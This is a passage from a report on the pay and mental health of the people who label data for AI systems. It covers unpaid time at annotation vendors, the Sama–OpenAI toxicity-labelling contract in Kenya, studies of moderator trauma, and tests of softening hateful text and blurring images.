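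A research team with a fixed grant has to choose between higher pay and more labels. At Prolific's typical upper limit of $20 an hour, a wage budget of $6,000 buys 300 hours of Bengali annotation, enough for three people to judge each of 2,000 prompts at three minutes per judgement. At $7.50 an hour, the same budget buys 800 hours, so the team could have eight people judge each prompt, or keep three and cover more than twice as many prompts. Neither choice is obviously right, but reviewers who see only the number of labels will tend to favour the lower rate.

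Many academic annotators are unpaid, like the Quechua volunteers in Peru. Their labels took months to arrive, partly because volunteers usually put off labelling when paid work comes along, and the lecturer who asked for their help had no wage to offer.

### Unpaid time

An advertised rate covers only the hours that the vendor counts as work. What an annotator really earns is:

effective rate = advertised rate × paid hours / (paid hours + unpaid hours)

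AlgorithmWatch describes a British man, John, who joined Outlier in December 2024 at $15 an hour, just above the minimum wage. After three months he had done about 36 hours of paid work and 12 hours of unpaid training. He had earned $540 for those 48 hours, or $11.25 an hour, which was below the minimum wage. He once spent two hours preparing for a project that never started.

AlgorithmWatch also quotes a 2022 study of platform workers in the Global South, who spent an average of 22.7 hours a week on the platform, 7.8 of them without pay. That is about 34 per cent of their time. Applying the two shares to Outlier's rates shows how much difference they make:

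| Share of time unpaid | English in India, $5.50 | Telugu in India, $7.50 | Finnish in Finland, $30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $5.50 | $7.50 | $30.00 |
| 25 per cent, as for John | $4.13 | $5.63 | $22.50 |
| 34 per cent, as in the 2022 study | $3.63 | $4.95 | $19.80 |

Bonuses recover only a little of the pay lost to unpaid time. Outlier reports that contributors earn 7.5 per cent more on average through its bonus scheme, which would raise the Telugu rate to about $8.06. With a quarter of the time unpaid, the annotator would still make only about $6.05 an hour.

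Annotators can also lose pay for reasons other than training. Outlier's contributors told AlgorithmWatch about unpaid meetings and a timer they had to pause when they went to the toilet. If a task took longer than Outlier allowed, they could continue at a reduced rate, but on some projects they got nothing if they missed the final deadline. One American teacher spent two hours correcting a document and faced losing the whole payment because of a fault they could not identify. A contributor in India worked about five hours a day for three days and earned roughly $20 to $30, but received none of it because Outlier suspended the account for an alleged policy breach.

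AlgorithmWatch contacted more than 200 data workers on four continents and interviewed over 50. People with a grievance may have been more willing to talk, so the interviews cannot show how common each problem is. Outlier did not answer AlgorithmWatch's specific questions about wage theft, but its recruitment pages confirm part of the account by stating in small print that lower rates apply to "non-core work", such as joining a project or working past the time limit.

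Time spent waiting for tasks is harder to count because no timer records it, even when an annotator checks the platform all evening. An annotator in Indonesia who worked for another vendor, Mindy Support, had no project in the month of the interview.

Annotators in less-resourced languages may lose a larger share of their time to unpaid training, because training takes about as long for a small project as for a large one. If joining a project takes four unpaid hours, the effective hourly rate falls by about 4 per cent over 100 hours of paid work, but by 25 per cent over 12 hours. Welo Data's Swahili project was to last only two weeks. If vendors have steady work in English but only occasional small batches in Swahili or Igbo, a Swahili annotator could earn less than an English one at the same advertised rate.

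### Minimum wages and living wages

Vendors defend their pay mainly by pointing to the flexibility of the work and to local standards. According to AlgorithmWatch, Scale AI told *Forbes* in 2023 that it was committed to paying "a living wage". Outlier's general manager, Xiaote Zhu, calls the work a flexible way to earn additional income and says tens of thousands of contributors together earned hundreds of millions of dollars in a year. Those totals are too vague to show a typical contributor's total or hourly earnings.

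The advertised rates often compare well with legal minimum wages. Outlier's $5.50 and Welo Data's $3.75 are well above the minimum wages in India and Kenya, even when a third of the working time is unpaid. A vendor could truthfully claim to pay more than the minimum wage, but that is a low standard for graduates and experienced linguists.

The claim is much weaker in rich countries, where vendors' rates leave little margin above the minimum wage. The £13.30 that Outlier offers English speakers in Britain is about 9 per cent above the £12.21 minimum wage that AlgorithmWatch cites from 2025. If more than about five minutes in every hour are unpaid, the annotator's hourly pay falls below that minimum. Contributors who included all their unpaid time told AlgorithmWatch that they earned around $4 an hour in Portugal, less than $5 in the United States and $7 in Germany. All three are below the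 local legal minimum.

Minimum wage laws generally protect employees, and Outlier treats its contributors as independent contractors. Steve McKinney, a former contractor, challenged this classification in a San Francisco court in December 2024. The complaint alleges that Scale AI misclassified its workers and paid McKinney only part of the $25 an hour it had promised him.

Whether annotators earn a living wage depends on how much work they get as well as on the hourly rate. Estimates of a living wage usually assume a full working week. Outlier tells Telugu applicants that most contributors work five to ten hours a week, which at $7.50 an hour comes to $37.50 to $75 a week. Some people want only those hours, and some get more. Outlier quotes an Italian contributor who had more than 30 hours of stable work each week. But a trainer for Mindy Support told AlgorithmWatch that the hourly pay was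 above the national minimum and still not enough to live on, because there were too few tasks.

Flexibility is valuable to people who care for children or elderly relatives. Mira Wallis, a researcher at Humboldt University in Berlin who has studied data workers, found that many accept the insecurity of data work in exchange for flexibility, but still struggle to combine the job with caregiving. Wallis told AlgorithmWatch that for some of them, the job is "the best of bad alternatives".

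## What happened when OpenAI bought toxicity labels in Kenya?

Annotators rarely find out what a client pays for an hour of their work. One exception is a job that Sama, a San Francisco vendor, did for OpenAI in Nairobi in 2021 and 2022, before the release of ChatGPT. Perrigo (2023) reconstructed the job in a TIME magazine investigation, *OpenAI Used Kenyan Workers on Less Than $2 Per Hour*, using hundreds of pages of the companies' internal documents, including payslips, and interviews with four Sama employees.

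### What the labels were for

OpenAI's earlier model GPT-3 tended to produce violent, sexist and racist text, so OpenAI wanted labelled examples to train a classifier to detect it. The classifier would run inside ChatGPT and block toxic answers before users saw them. It could also remove toxic text from the training data of later models. An OpenAI spokesperson confirmed to Perrigo that Sama's staff had contributed to both uses.

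In late 2021 OpenAI signed three contracts with Sama, worth about $200,000 in total, for labelling descriptions of sexual abuse, hate speech and violence. OpenAI began sending passages that November and sent tens of thousands in all. According to Perrigo, Sama split around three dozen people into three teams, one for each subject. Rowe (2023) puts the number at 51 in *‘It’s destroyed me completely’*, a report for the *Guardian*. Staff turnover might explain the difference.

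Most of these people were "agents", who read each passage and chose a label. Quality analysts, who were more senior, checked the agents' choices. Richard Mathenge, who led a team, described some of the labels to a technology journalist. *He Helped Train ChatGPT. It Traumatized Him* (Kantrowitz, 2023) lists child sexual abuse material, erotic content, illegal content and nonsexual content among the options.

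Some passages were hard to label. In March 2022 a Sama employee asked OpenAI's researchers whether a story counted as sexual violence if a character who had not consented later seemed to take part willingly. The document that Perrigo saw contains no reply. Without an answer, two careful annotators could easily have given the story different labels.

### How much the annotators read

Sama and its former staff disagree about the workload. The last column of the table shows the average time per passage, assuming a nine-hour shift without breaks.

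| Account | Passages per shift | Average time per passage |
|---|---|---|
| Sama's spokesperson | 70 | 7 min 43 s |
| Three employees interviewed by Perrigo | 150 to 250 | 3 min 36 s to 2 min 10 s |
| Mophat Okinyi, interviewed by Rowe | up to 700 | 46 s |

The passages ran from around 100 words to well over 1,000. Someone who reads 240 words a minute needs 25 seconds for the shortest and more than four minutes for one of more than 1,000 words. Sama's figure therefore leaves time to read almost any passage carefully. An annotator could manage 250 passages only if most were short, and 700 only if nearly all were close to 100 words. But Okinyi may have had a different task, since Kantrowitz describes him as a quality analyst, and checking someone else's label can be quicker than choosing one.

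The total value of the contracts gives a rough check on how many passages workers labelled per shift. OpenAI told Perrigo that the contracts came to about $150,000. At the agreed rate of $12.50 an hour, that would pay for 12,000 hours, or about 1,300 shifts. Workers would have produced roughly 93,000 labels at 70 passages a shift, or between 200,000 and 330,000 at 150 to 250. The lower total fits "tens of thousands" of passages better, unless several people read each passage or the staff worked more hours than Sama billed.

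### Where the $12.50 went

OpenAI's contracts set a rate of $12.50 an hour. CBS News' *Kenyan workers with AI jobs thought they had tickets to the future* cites documents with the same figure and specifies that it was per worker. Agents received a basic salary of 21,000 Kenyan shillings (about $170) a month, and a bonus of about $70 because the material was explicit. They could also earn commission for speed and accuracy.

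| Who | Take-home pay per hour | Share of $12.50 |
|---|---|---|
| Agents, according to Perrigo | $1.32 to $1.44 | 11 to 12 per cent |
| Quality analysts, according to Perrigo | up to $2 | up to 16 per cent |
| Staff on the project, according to Sama | $1.46 to $3.74 | 12 to 30 per cent |

Mathenge gave Kantrowitz an even lower figure of about $1 an hour, sometimes less. Kenya has no universal minimum wage, but the minimum for a receptionist in Nairobi was $1.52 an hour at the time. An agent who met every target still took home less than that, although the comparison is a little unfair to Sama if the receptionist's minimum is before tax.

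Sama explained the gap by saying that the $12.50 covered all its costs, including infrastructure, benefits, quality analysts and team leaders. This is reasonable, since a client's hourly rate always pays for more than one person's wages. Suppose that Sama billed only for agents' hours, and that every ten agents needed one analyst on $2 an hour and one team leader on $3.74, the top of Sama's range. In one hour, this team would bring in $125, and its twelve members would take home about $20 in total, or 16 per cent. If tax and benefits doubled the cost of employing them, Sama would still have about two-thirds of the money for offices, computers, management and profit. Its accounts for the project are not public, so outsiders cannot tell how much it kept as profit.

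Judging by the totals, the workers' share may have been somewhat larger. Thirty-six people working full time would work 12,000 hours in less than eight weeks, but the project lasted about four months. Perhaps the teams were smaller for part of that time, or Sama billed for fewer hours than its staff worked. If all 36 had taken home $240 a month for four months, they would have received about $35,000, or 23 per cent of the $150,000.

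Sama's pay figures are hard to reconcile. Condia, an African technology publication, quotes a Sama statement that gives its pay as 26,600 to 40,000 shillings a month, or $210 to $323. An agent's salary and bonus, which total about 29,600 shillings, fall within that range. But over 20 nine-hour shifts, the monthly range works out at $1.17 to $1.79 an hour, far below $3.74, the upper limit Sama gave Perrigo. The monthly figures may describe other jobs at Sama. The company declined to tell Perrigo which roles earned the higher hourly rates.

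Sama also called its pay more than double the Kenyan minimum wage and well above a living wage. OpenAI told Perrigo that Sama was responsible for managing pay and mental health support. This arrangement meant the client could agree to a price many times the local wage without deciding, or necessarily knowing, what the annotators would be paid. Doubling the agents' take-home pay for all 12,000 hours would have cost about $17,000 more before tax, a small sum for a company that was discussing a valuation of $29 billion by the time Perrigo's article appeared.

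### What the workers reported

All four employees who spoke to Perrigo said the work had left them mentally scarred, and one described recurring visions of something he had read. Okinyi told Kantrowitz about insomnia, anxiety, depression and panic attacks. His wife left him, which he blames on the work. Mathenge noticed team members becoming withdrawn and reluctant to come to work. These are the workers' own accounts, not clinical assessments.

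The workers and Sama also disagree about counselling. Perrigo's interviewees said sessions were unhelpful, and rare because of the pressure to be productive. One said managers had repeatedly refused requests for individual sessions. Sama's spokesperson replied that employees were entitled to group and individual sessions with licensed therapists, who were available at any time. Both accounts could be true if employees had a right to counselling but too little time to use it. OpenAI had understood that workers could refuse any task without penalty and that Sama would limit their exposure to explicit material.

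Mathenge and Okinyi also said they were proud of making ChatGPT safer. Mathenge had previously labelled images for self-driving cars at Sama and had been glad to find work during the pandemic.

### How the contract ended

In February 2022 Sama started a separate pilot project to collect sexual and violent images for OpenAI. It delivered 1,400 of them for $787.50, or about 56 cents each. A billing document classed some as child sexual abuse, and such images are illegal to possess in the United States. OpenAI said it had never wanted these images and had not opened them, and it blamed a miscommunication. According to Sama, the original agreement did not mention illegal content, and OpenAI added those categories in later instructions. Sama ended the pilot, dismissed the people who had accepted the request without proper vetting, and gave notice on all its other work for OpenAI.

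Managers gave four employees a different reason for ending the work. On 14 February TIME had published Perrigo's earlier investigation of Sama's content moderators for Facebook, some of whom earned as little as $1.50 an hour. Three days later Sama's chief executive, Wendy Gonzalez, told senior colleagues that the company would wind down the OpenAI work. Sama later told Rowe that it had wanted to focus on labelling images for computer vision. The Standard's *Parliament told to investigate AI firm working conditions* reports that Sama described the OpenAI work as a pilot project that it had not completed. The timing suggests that bad publicity played a part, but the dispute over images happened in the same month and could have ended the work by itself.

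Sama delivered its last labels in March 2022, eight months ahead of schedule. Its human resources staff told the teams that the company no longer wanted to expose them to such material. One employee recalled the workers' reply: "for us, it was a way to provide for our families." Most of the workers moved to other projects without the $70 monthly bonus, and the rest lost their jobs. Sama says it gave full notice and offered everyone other work. It offered Alex Kairu a job labelling pictures of cars, but he told Rowe that his mental health was already getting worse and that he wished someone had asked how he was.

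### The petition to parliament

In July 2023 Mathenge, Okinyi, Kairu and Bill Mulinya petitioned Kenya's National Assembly on behalf of the team. They complained that their temporary contracts had not described the job properly, that they had received no psychological support, and that the work had stopped abruptly when they were already ill. As Musau (2023), in *Kenyan moderators behind ChatGPT want parliament to probe OpenAI, Sama over exploitation*, reports, they asked parliament to:

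- investigate working conditions at Sama and at other companies that do such work for foreign technology firms;
- examine whether the Ministry of Labour had protected young Kenyans in these jobs;
- withdraw the licences of companies that contribute to exploitation;
- regulate the outsourcing of harmful technology work, and extend employment law to outsourced workers;
- recognise exposure to harmful content as an occupational hazard.

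None of these requests concerned a particular wage. In ITWeb Africa's *OpenAI responds to Kenya’s ‘toxic work’ petition*, OpenAI acknowledged that the work was challenging and said it had its own wellness standards for annotators. It did not respond to the specific claims about illness and missing support.

Parliament may never have considered the petition. The National Assembly's *Petitions Tracker 2026* (2026) lists 118 petitions presented between November 2022 and August 2026, and none is about OpenAI, Sama or data labelling. The numbering has gaps, so the list may be incomplete. It does include a petition to ban TikTok, which the Speaker presented in August 2023, and the House adopted a committee report on that petition in 2026. When AFP, the French news agency, later reported on Kenya's data labellers, the country still had not passed the kind of law the petitioners wanted.

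### Which language were the passages in?

The passages were almost certainly in English, though none of these accounts specifies the language. Perrigo traced one passage to an erotica website by searching for its text, and Rowe read samples that seemed to come from chat forums. Neither mentions translation or any Kenyan language. Rowe also lists Nairobi's many English speakers as one reason companies send such work there.

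If the passages were in English, OpenAI employed a team who probably also spoke Swahili, and in many cases another Kenyan language such as Kikuyu or Luo, to produce safety data for the language that already had the most. The annotators on the hate speech team would probably have recognised *madoadoa* as election hate speech, but they would have had no occasion to label it in English passages. Swahili users may have benefited slightly, because models carry over part of what they learn in one language to another, but the project would have added no Swahili safety data.

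The project was also large by the standards of less-resourced languages. Speakers need about 600 hours to write and label a set of 2,000 prompts, so 12,000 hours would be enough for 20 sets. OpenAI had access to suitable annotators, an office and supervisors, at a price it was willing to pay, so neither high wages nor a shortage of speakers can explain why it did not get Swahili labels from the same team. The simpler explanation is that OpenAI was building a product mainly for English and ordered the data it needed for that.

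### How typical was the contract?

The evidence for this contract is unusually good. Payslips and contracts support the main figures, several workers have spoken under their own names, and both companies confirmed parts of the story. It shows that OpenAI bought safety data at a price several times what the annotators earned, and left their pay and care to the vendor.

This case does not establish how large the gap usually is. Perrigo had already investigated Sama's work for Facebook, so he did not pick this contract at random from the industry. Sama's agents were also employees who worked in an office for a monthly salary, while many annotators are freelancers. A platform with no office to run might keep a smaller share of the client's money, or make a larger profit.

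Conditions can change within one vendor too. Fairwork, a University of Oxford research project that scores companies on working conditions, recorded 22 changes or new commitments at Sama between 2023 and 2025, including changes to its salary floors and overtime policies, but still gave the company three points out of ten. Sama left content moderation and text work in March 2023. *Former Meta and OpenAI Contractor Sama Liquidates, Citing Lawsuits* (Perrigo, 2026) reported in November 2026 that the company was winding down.

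The contract is least informative about the quality of the labels. OpenAI used them in ChatGPT, so they were evidently good enough to be useful despite the low pay and the distress annotators reported. But no one has publicly compared them with labels from a better-paid or less hurried team, which might have made fewer mistakes on the same passages.

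## What does labelling toxic material do to annotators?

Four Sama employees told Perrigo that the OpenAI work had scarred them, but they could not know how common their experience was. Researchers have studied the question mainly among content moderators, and none of the main studies focuses on people who label toxic text for AI companies. In two surveys, between a quarter and a third of moderators reported moderate to severe distress. In the one study that also used diagnostic interviews, far fewer met the criteria for post-traumatic stress disorder.

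### Symptoms and diagnoses

People with post-traumatic stress disorder (PTSD) relive a traumatic event in intrusive memories or nightmares, avoid reminders of it and stay constantly on guard. Gauthier, Ali and colleagues (2025) explain in *I've Seen Enough* that the American diagnostic manual, DSM-5, also allows the diagnosis after repeated exposure to the details of other people's trauma, but films and pictures count only if the person views them for work. A moderator who reviews footage of murders every day could therefore meet this exposure criterion.

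*Secondary Trauma by Internet Content Moderation* (Martinez-Sadurni, Casanovas and colleagues, 2024) describes a patient in Barcelona, a 35-year-old woman with no psychiatric history. After five years of moderating material that included sexual assault and paedophilia, she had daily panic attacks and vivid nightmares, and feared intensely for her son's safety. Therapy and an antidepressant only partly relieved her symptoms.

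Social workers, police officers and others who deal with people's suffering can develop secondary traumatic stress, which has symptoms similar to those of post-traumatic stress disorder. It is not a separate diagnosis in DSM-5. Burnout is exhaustion and hopelessness caused by the demands of a job. Long shifts and strict targets can cause it even when the material is harmless.

Most studies measure these conditions with questionnaires. On Gauthier and colleagues' PTSD questionnaire, people rate each symptom from 0 to 4, and a total of 27.5 or more counts as probable PTSD. For a diagnosis, a trained interviewer has to establish that the person experienced a qualifying event and that the symptoms fit the official criteria.

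Questionnaires can greatly overstate how common a rare disorder is. Suppose that 5 of 100 workers have PTSD. A questionnaire correctly flags 4 of them, but it also wrongly flags 19 of the other 95, perhaps because they are depressed or sleeping badly. It therefore flags 23 workers, only 4 of whom have PTSD.

Gauthier and colleagues studied 19 moderators in the Seattle area. Five scored above the questionnaire's cut-off, but an interview identified current PTSD in only one. With so few people, the true rate of current PTSD could be anywhere from below 1 per cent to about 26 per cent.

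Interviewers found a current mood disorder in three of the 19 moderators and past major depression in 11. They also interviewed 26 data labellers and technical support workers, who had similar incomes and hours but did not expect to see distressing material. None of this group had a current mood disorder, and seven had had major depression in the past. The comparison suggests that ordinary labelling is less harmful than moderation, although some of the moderators' depression may have begun before they took the job. Hazardous drinking, however, was more common in the comparison group.

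### Surveys of moderators

*Content moderator mental health, secondary trauma and wellbeing* (Spence and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of moderators who were recruited through professional networks and social media and encouraged to pass it on. Of those who took part, 188 completed the CORE-10, a set of ten questions about anxiety, depression, trauma and daily functioning over the past week. Among these 188, 34.6 per cent reported moderate to severe distress and 6.9 per cent scored in the healthy range.

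Moderators who saw distressing material every day scored worse than those who saw it less than once a month. The gap was no longer statistically significant once the researchers controlled for whether colleagues were supportive, whether moderators heard how their work helped users, and whether they felt bad about taking breaks.

People whose job had harmed them may have been more likely to answer the first survey, and nobody knows how many moderators ignored the invitation. Spence and DeMarco (2025) reduced this problem in *Content Moderator Mental Health and Associations with Coping Styles* by surveying a single international entertainment company, where 160 of about 200 moderators answered. Of these, 24.4 per cent reported moderate to severe distress, and the same percentage scored in the healthy range. The first survey may well have attracted people in distress, but the company's moderators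 were also younger, newer to the job and more often male than the first survey's respondents. For comparison, Spence and DeMarco cite an earlier study in which 17.2 per cent of students had moderate to severe distress.

At this company, too, moderators who saw distressing material daily were more distressed, by about 4.5 points on a 40-point scale. Those who saw it weekly or monthly scored almost the same as those who rarely or never did, which looks more like a threshold than a steady increase with exposure. But the survey took place at one point in time, and moderators who were already distressed may have noticed more upsetting posts.

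The findings on coping also don't establish cause. Moderators who dealt directly with the source of a problem reported less distress than others, while those who relied on avoidance, such as denial or substance use, reported more. But people may also start drinking because they are already distressed. Moderators who used the company's wellbeing service had fewer symptoms of secondary trauma, but using it had no clear link to general distress. Nearly a third of moderators had at least some concern about confidentiality, and this group was more distressed.

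Gauthier and colleagues also surveyed 166 moderators recruited in India, Colombia, Mexico and the Philippines. About a quarter (25.9 per cent) scored above the cut-off for probable PTSD. The paper's other PTSD figure, 47.8 per cent, covers only the 90 people who reported a qualifying trauma. Nearly half of all the moderators surveyed (48.5 per cent) scored above the cut-off for depression. Daily hours spent on distressing material had no clear relationship with symptoms, but most moderators spent about four hours or less, so the survey provides little evidence about people who do it for a whole shift. Microsoft paid for the research but had no role in its design or analysis.

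### The resilience programme at TaskUs

Following the same people over time could show whether their health gets worse in the job. Savio, Balammal and colleagues (2025) attempted this in *Longitudinal comparison of psychological outcomes of professional content moderators*. All six authors worked for TaskUs, the outsourcing company that employed the moderators and ran the resilience programme under study. In paid sessions during their shifts, moderators used role play, games and discussion to practise skills such as calming the nervous system.

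The surveys ran for 18 months, from May 2022 to November 2023, but each person's follow-up was shorter. Of 311 moderators, 131 answered at all three stages of their employment, on average about 2, 8 and 14 months after joining. Their average scores barely moved on scales that run from 10 to 50:

| Measure | 2 months | 8 months | 14 months |
|---|---|---|---|
| Secondary traumatic stress | 20.2 | 20.4 | 21.2 |
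| Burnout | 16.9 | 17.7 | 18.0 |
| Satisfaction from helping others | 45.2 | 44.6 | 43.6 |

Scores up to 22 count as low. The increase in secondary traumatic stress could easily be due to chance. The changes in burnout and satisfaction from the first survey to the last were statistically significant but small. Savio and colleagues suggest that the programme may have helped keep moderators stable.

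The results are encouraging for these 131 people, but they are weak evidence of the programme's effect because there was no comparison group. TaskUs also tests applicants, partly to screen out those likely to suffer, so its moderators may have been unusually resilient from the start.

Another problem is that 180 people have no third result. Based on the published averages, their mean burnout score at the second survey was about 19.4, compared with 17.7 for those who answered all three. Some had joined too late to reach the third survey, but others may have resigned, and Savio and colleagues could not tell which. If the most exhausted moderators left, the average for those who remained would make the job look better than it was.

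Savio and colleagues argue that denying some moderators the programme would have been unethical. That argument depends on the programme working, which only a comparison could establish. TaskUs could have introduced it to different teams at different times and compared the teams that had started with those still waiting.

### The Kenyan medical reports

The highest rate of PTSD comes from a lawsuit against Meta and Sama. Stockwell (2024) reports in *Facebook inflicted 'lifelong trauma' on Kenyan content moderators, campaigners say* that lawyers filed medical evidence with a Nairobi court on 4 December 2024. Ian Kanyanya, head of mental health services at Kenyatta National Hospital, had assessed 144 people who moderated Facebook posts for Sama between 2019 and 2023. He classed 81 per cent of them as having severe PTSD. The Standard's *The human cost of keeping social media clean* adds that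 he also diagnosed generalised anxiety disorder and major depressive disorder.

A psychiatrist's assessment is normally stronger evidence than a questionnaire, although Stockwell does not describe Kanyanya's method. Of the 185 claimants, 144 volunteered to be assessed. Even if none of the other 41 had severe PTSD, the rate among all claimants would be 63 per cent.

But claimants differ from other moderators. People who became ill have more reason to join such a case, and those seeking compensation have a reason to emphasise their symptoms. Sama also made all 260 moderators at its Nairobi hub redundant in 2023. Kanyanya examined the claimants about a year after they stopped moderating and, according to The Citizen's *PTSD, depression and anxiety*, found many "still in a precarious emotional state". The content may have done lasting damage, but unemployment and a long legal dispute could have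 made it worse.

Foxglove, a British non-profit that supports the case, told CNN that the work had traumatised "100 percent" of those tested. The 81 per cent figure supports a narrower claim, that more than a hundred people from one workplace had severe PTSD. Meta declined to comment on the medical reports because of the litigation. *Meta Faces Fresh Pressure Over Content Moderators' Mental Health* (Ngugi, 2026) describes a new call by The Oversight Lab, a human rights organisation, for compensation.

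### Why the estimates differ

Much of the variation comes from whom the researchers assessed and what they measured:

| Source | People assessed | How they were found | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spence and colleagues | 188 | Professional networks and social media | 34.6 per cent with moderate to severe distress |
| Spence and DeMarco | 160 | One company, 80 per cent of moderators | 24.4 per cent with moderate to severe distress |
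| Gauthier and colleagues, four countries | 166 | Emails to contractors | 25.9 per cent above the PTSD cut-off |
| Gauthier and colleagues, United States | 19 | Emails, online posts and flyers | 26.3 per cent above the PTSD cut-off, 5.3 per cent diagnosed |
| Kanyanya, as reported by Stockwell | 144 | Claimants in a lawsuit | 81 per cent classed as having severe PTSD |

Most of Spence and DeMarco's moderators saw distressing material weekly or less often, whereas Kanyanya described daily exposure to murder, suicide and child abuse. This difference in working conditions probably also explains part of the difference between the figures.

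Nobody assessed these moderators before they started the job, so researchers cannot separate the harm done by the work from problems the moderators already had. A survey of current staff can also understate the harm, because it misses anyone who has already left due to illness.

Secrecy makes better studies difficult. GIZ's *Invisible Workers, Visible Harms* (2026) found that confidentiality agreements routinely stop workers from reporting harm. Companies also have reason to keep their own research private, because evidence that the job makes people ill could help employees sue. Spence and DeMarco's data, for example, are closed at the company's request. *Measuring the Mental Health of Content Reviewers, a Systematic Review* (2025) adds that there are few studies and little agreement on what they should measure.

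### Reading and writing for AI

Moderators often watch videos, while many AI annotators mainly read. Text may be less vivid, but readers can still picture what it describes. In Gauthier and colleagues' international sample, moderators who frequently thought in images had more severe PTSD symptoms, but the American sample did not show the same pattern. Neither result separates moderators who mainly read from those who mainly watch.

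In a virtual reality experiment, participants had to give electric shocks to a virtual learner when she answered questions wrongly. They knew she was not real but still showed physical signs of stress. The reaction was weaker when she communicated only by text, but it did not disappear. A short experiment cannot show what months of reading toxic material would do. The accounts from the OpenAI contract suggest that text alone can cause lasting distress, but they do not show how often this happens.

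*When Testing AI Tests Us* (Pendse, Gergle and colleagues, 2025) is about red-teamers. Unlike moderators, who judge material that someone else has made, red-teamers have to get the model to produce it. To get propaganda against people from Marram, for example, a red-teamer has to think like someone who hates them, then read the result, record how harmful it is, and start again.

Pendse and colleagues call this "interactional labor". They worry especially about moral injury, the guilt and shame that can follow when people do something that violates their deepest moral beliefs, or fail to prevent it. They point out that American veterans who had killed in war had more symptoms of PTSD than other veterans, even after researchers accounted for exposure to violence. Slaughterhouse workers, too, have higher rates of depression and anxiety.

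Red-teaming could plausibly harm the people who do it, even though they hurt nobody and know that the other party is a machine. Pendse and colleagues support this with the virtual reality experiment, which shows that such knowledge does not prevent stress. However, a stressful session in a laboratory is very different from an illness.

Direct evidence on red-teamers is limited and mixed. Pendse and colleagues cite research in which red-teamers reported guilt, nightmares and intrusive thoughts, but also an Anthropic study in which they felt positive about their tasks. Neither shows how common harm is. Pendse and colleagues also misquote the survey of 188 moderators. They write that 93.1 per cent had moderate to severe distress, but the correct figure is 34.6 per cent, and 93.1 per cent is the share who scored anywhere outside the healthy range.

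Annotators may also lack feedback on how their work helps users. Such feedback seems to help moderators, since those who received it were less distressed in Spence and colleagues' survey. Annotators cannot get it if they don't know which system their labels will train.

### Annotators in less-resourced languages

Research on harm has largely missed people who work only in less-resourced languages. Gauthier and colleagues required participants to speak English, and everyone in Spence and DeMarco's sample could read and speak it. Spence and colleagues left African moderators out of their main analysis because there were too few of them. Annotators who work in less-resourced languages may face additional risks.

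Annotators may see people they know in the material they label. In *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*, Hellerstein (2023) describes a Sama moderator, under the pseudonym Wabe, who saw friends in the material he was reviewing within a few weeks of starting. One case doesn't show how often this happens, but it is probably more common in smaller languages, because their posts come from fewer places. Posts in Luo come mostly from communities around Lake Victoria, while English posts come from dozens of countries.

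The people who best recognise an insult such as "ladder-borrower" are often its targets. Outsiders might find the posts less distressing to read, but they may miss the insult.

Mental health care is often hard to find. GIZ reports that support from people trained in trauma is extremely limited for data workers in South Asia, Southeast Asia and sub-Saharan Africa. The systematic review of content reviewers also lists a shortage of mental health professionals and the range of languages and cultures as obstacles to supporting them. TaskUs had local staff adapt its sessions to cultural norms, which is easier for a large employer than for a university team with three annotators. None of these studies measures how much the shortage of care worsens annotators' health.

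Annotators in these languages may also have few colleagues who understand what they are reading. Small teams do exist, as X's single moderator for Bulgarian shows. Spence and colleagues found less distress among moderators with supportive colleagues, and Gauthier and colleagues found more severe symptoms of PTSD and depression among international moderators who discussed their job with fewer people. Working alone in a language could plausibly increase the harm, but nobody has compared small language teams with large ones. Isolated annotators might also talk to colleagues who work in other languages.

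If one of three Quechua annotators becomes ill and stops work, the project loses a third of its judgements until it finds another speaker. An English project could replace an annotator much more easily. Distress could therefore reduce the supply of safety data most in languages that already have few annotators, although none of these studies recorded how many people left because of it.

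## Can annotators be protected without weakening the labels?

A project can try to protect its annotators by softening the material or giving each person less of it, but either choice may change the labels. Researchers have tested softening in experiments, but nobody seems to have tested how limiting each person's exposure affects a dataset.

### Softening the text

*HateBuffer* (Park, Kim and colleagues, 2025) tested softened Korean text with 80 people, 11 of whom had moderated an online community. Each person played a moderator for a fictional news site, rated how hateful 100 reader comments were from 1 to 5, and decided whether to delete each one. Half of the comments were hateful.

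The researchers formed four groups of 20, balanced by age, gender and sensitivity to hate speech. One group saw the original comments, including one that blamed women for Korea's "downfall". Another saw the same comments with a grey box over the target, such as "women". A third saw the target, but GPT-4o had softened the wording, for example by changing "downfall" to "embarrassing moment". The last group got both changes and could click to reveal the original words.

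| What the group saw | Mood, before and after (−24 to +24) | Fatigue, before and after | Mean severity of hateful comments | Hateful comments deleted | Minutes taken |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original comments | 12.00, 1.95 | 2.60, 9.05 | 3.94 | 62% | 18 |
| Target hidden | 10.65, 2.70 | 2.25, 6.20 | 3.56 | 54% | 18 |
| Wording softened | 10.35, 0.20 | 2.80, 8.35 | 3.66 | 67% | 26 |
| Both, with originals on request | 10.35, −0.30 | 3.75, 10.50 | 3.58 | 71% | 25 |

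Mood and fatigue worsened in every group, and no group did significantly better than the people who read the originals. Even so, 75 per cent of those asked about the softened wording agreed that it had protected them. Park and colleagues suggest that the extra seven or eight minutes of reading, and the effort of guessing the original words, may have cancelled out the benefit. A session this short can't show how the software would affect people over months of work.

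Accuracy was between 75 and 80 per cent in all four groups, and the differences in deletions were not statistically significant. But groups of 20 are too small to rule out a serious loss. Judging by the published spread of scores, hiding the target could have lowered the share of hateful comments deleted by as much as 27 percentage points, or raised it by 11.

The severity ratings did change significantly. People who saw altered comments rated them about 0.3 to 0.4 points lower. Suppose a dataset labels a comment hateful if its average rating is at least 3.5. A comment that would average 3.7 in its original wording would drop to about 3.3 or 3.4 and be labelled not hateful. A classifier trained on the original text with this label would learn to let similar comments through.

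If every annotator worked with the same software, the developer could lower the threshold to compensate. This would not work if only some languages used it, or if some comments' scores shifted much more than others. Insulting names for a group are an obvious difficulty. In interviews, people who had been unable to reveal the original comments wanted to delete some they had kept, often because the software had hidden or neutralised such a name. A grey box over "ladder-borrower" would leave "Another … has opened a shop on our street", which is not offensive.

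The software also needs a way to identify which words to soften. Park and colleagues used a language model fluent in Korean and a Korean dataset in which people had already marked the targets and offensive expressions. In a language without such a dataset, someone would first have to read and mark the originals.

### Blurring images

Facebook lets its moderators view images blurred or in greyscale. Lewitzka, Liebeknecht and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating image modification as a harm reduction approach in content moderation*, tested both methods on 309 people in the United States, few of whom had been moderators. Each person saw 32 images, most disturbing, in a randomly assigned format (original, blurred or greyscale), and judged whether each image broke rules modelled on Facebook's. Afterwards they read science articles for five minutes and pressed a key whenever one of the images came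 to mind.

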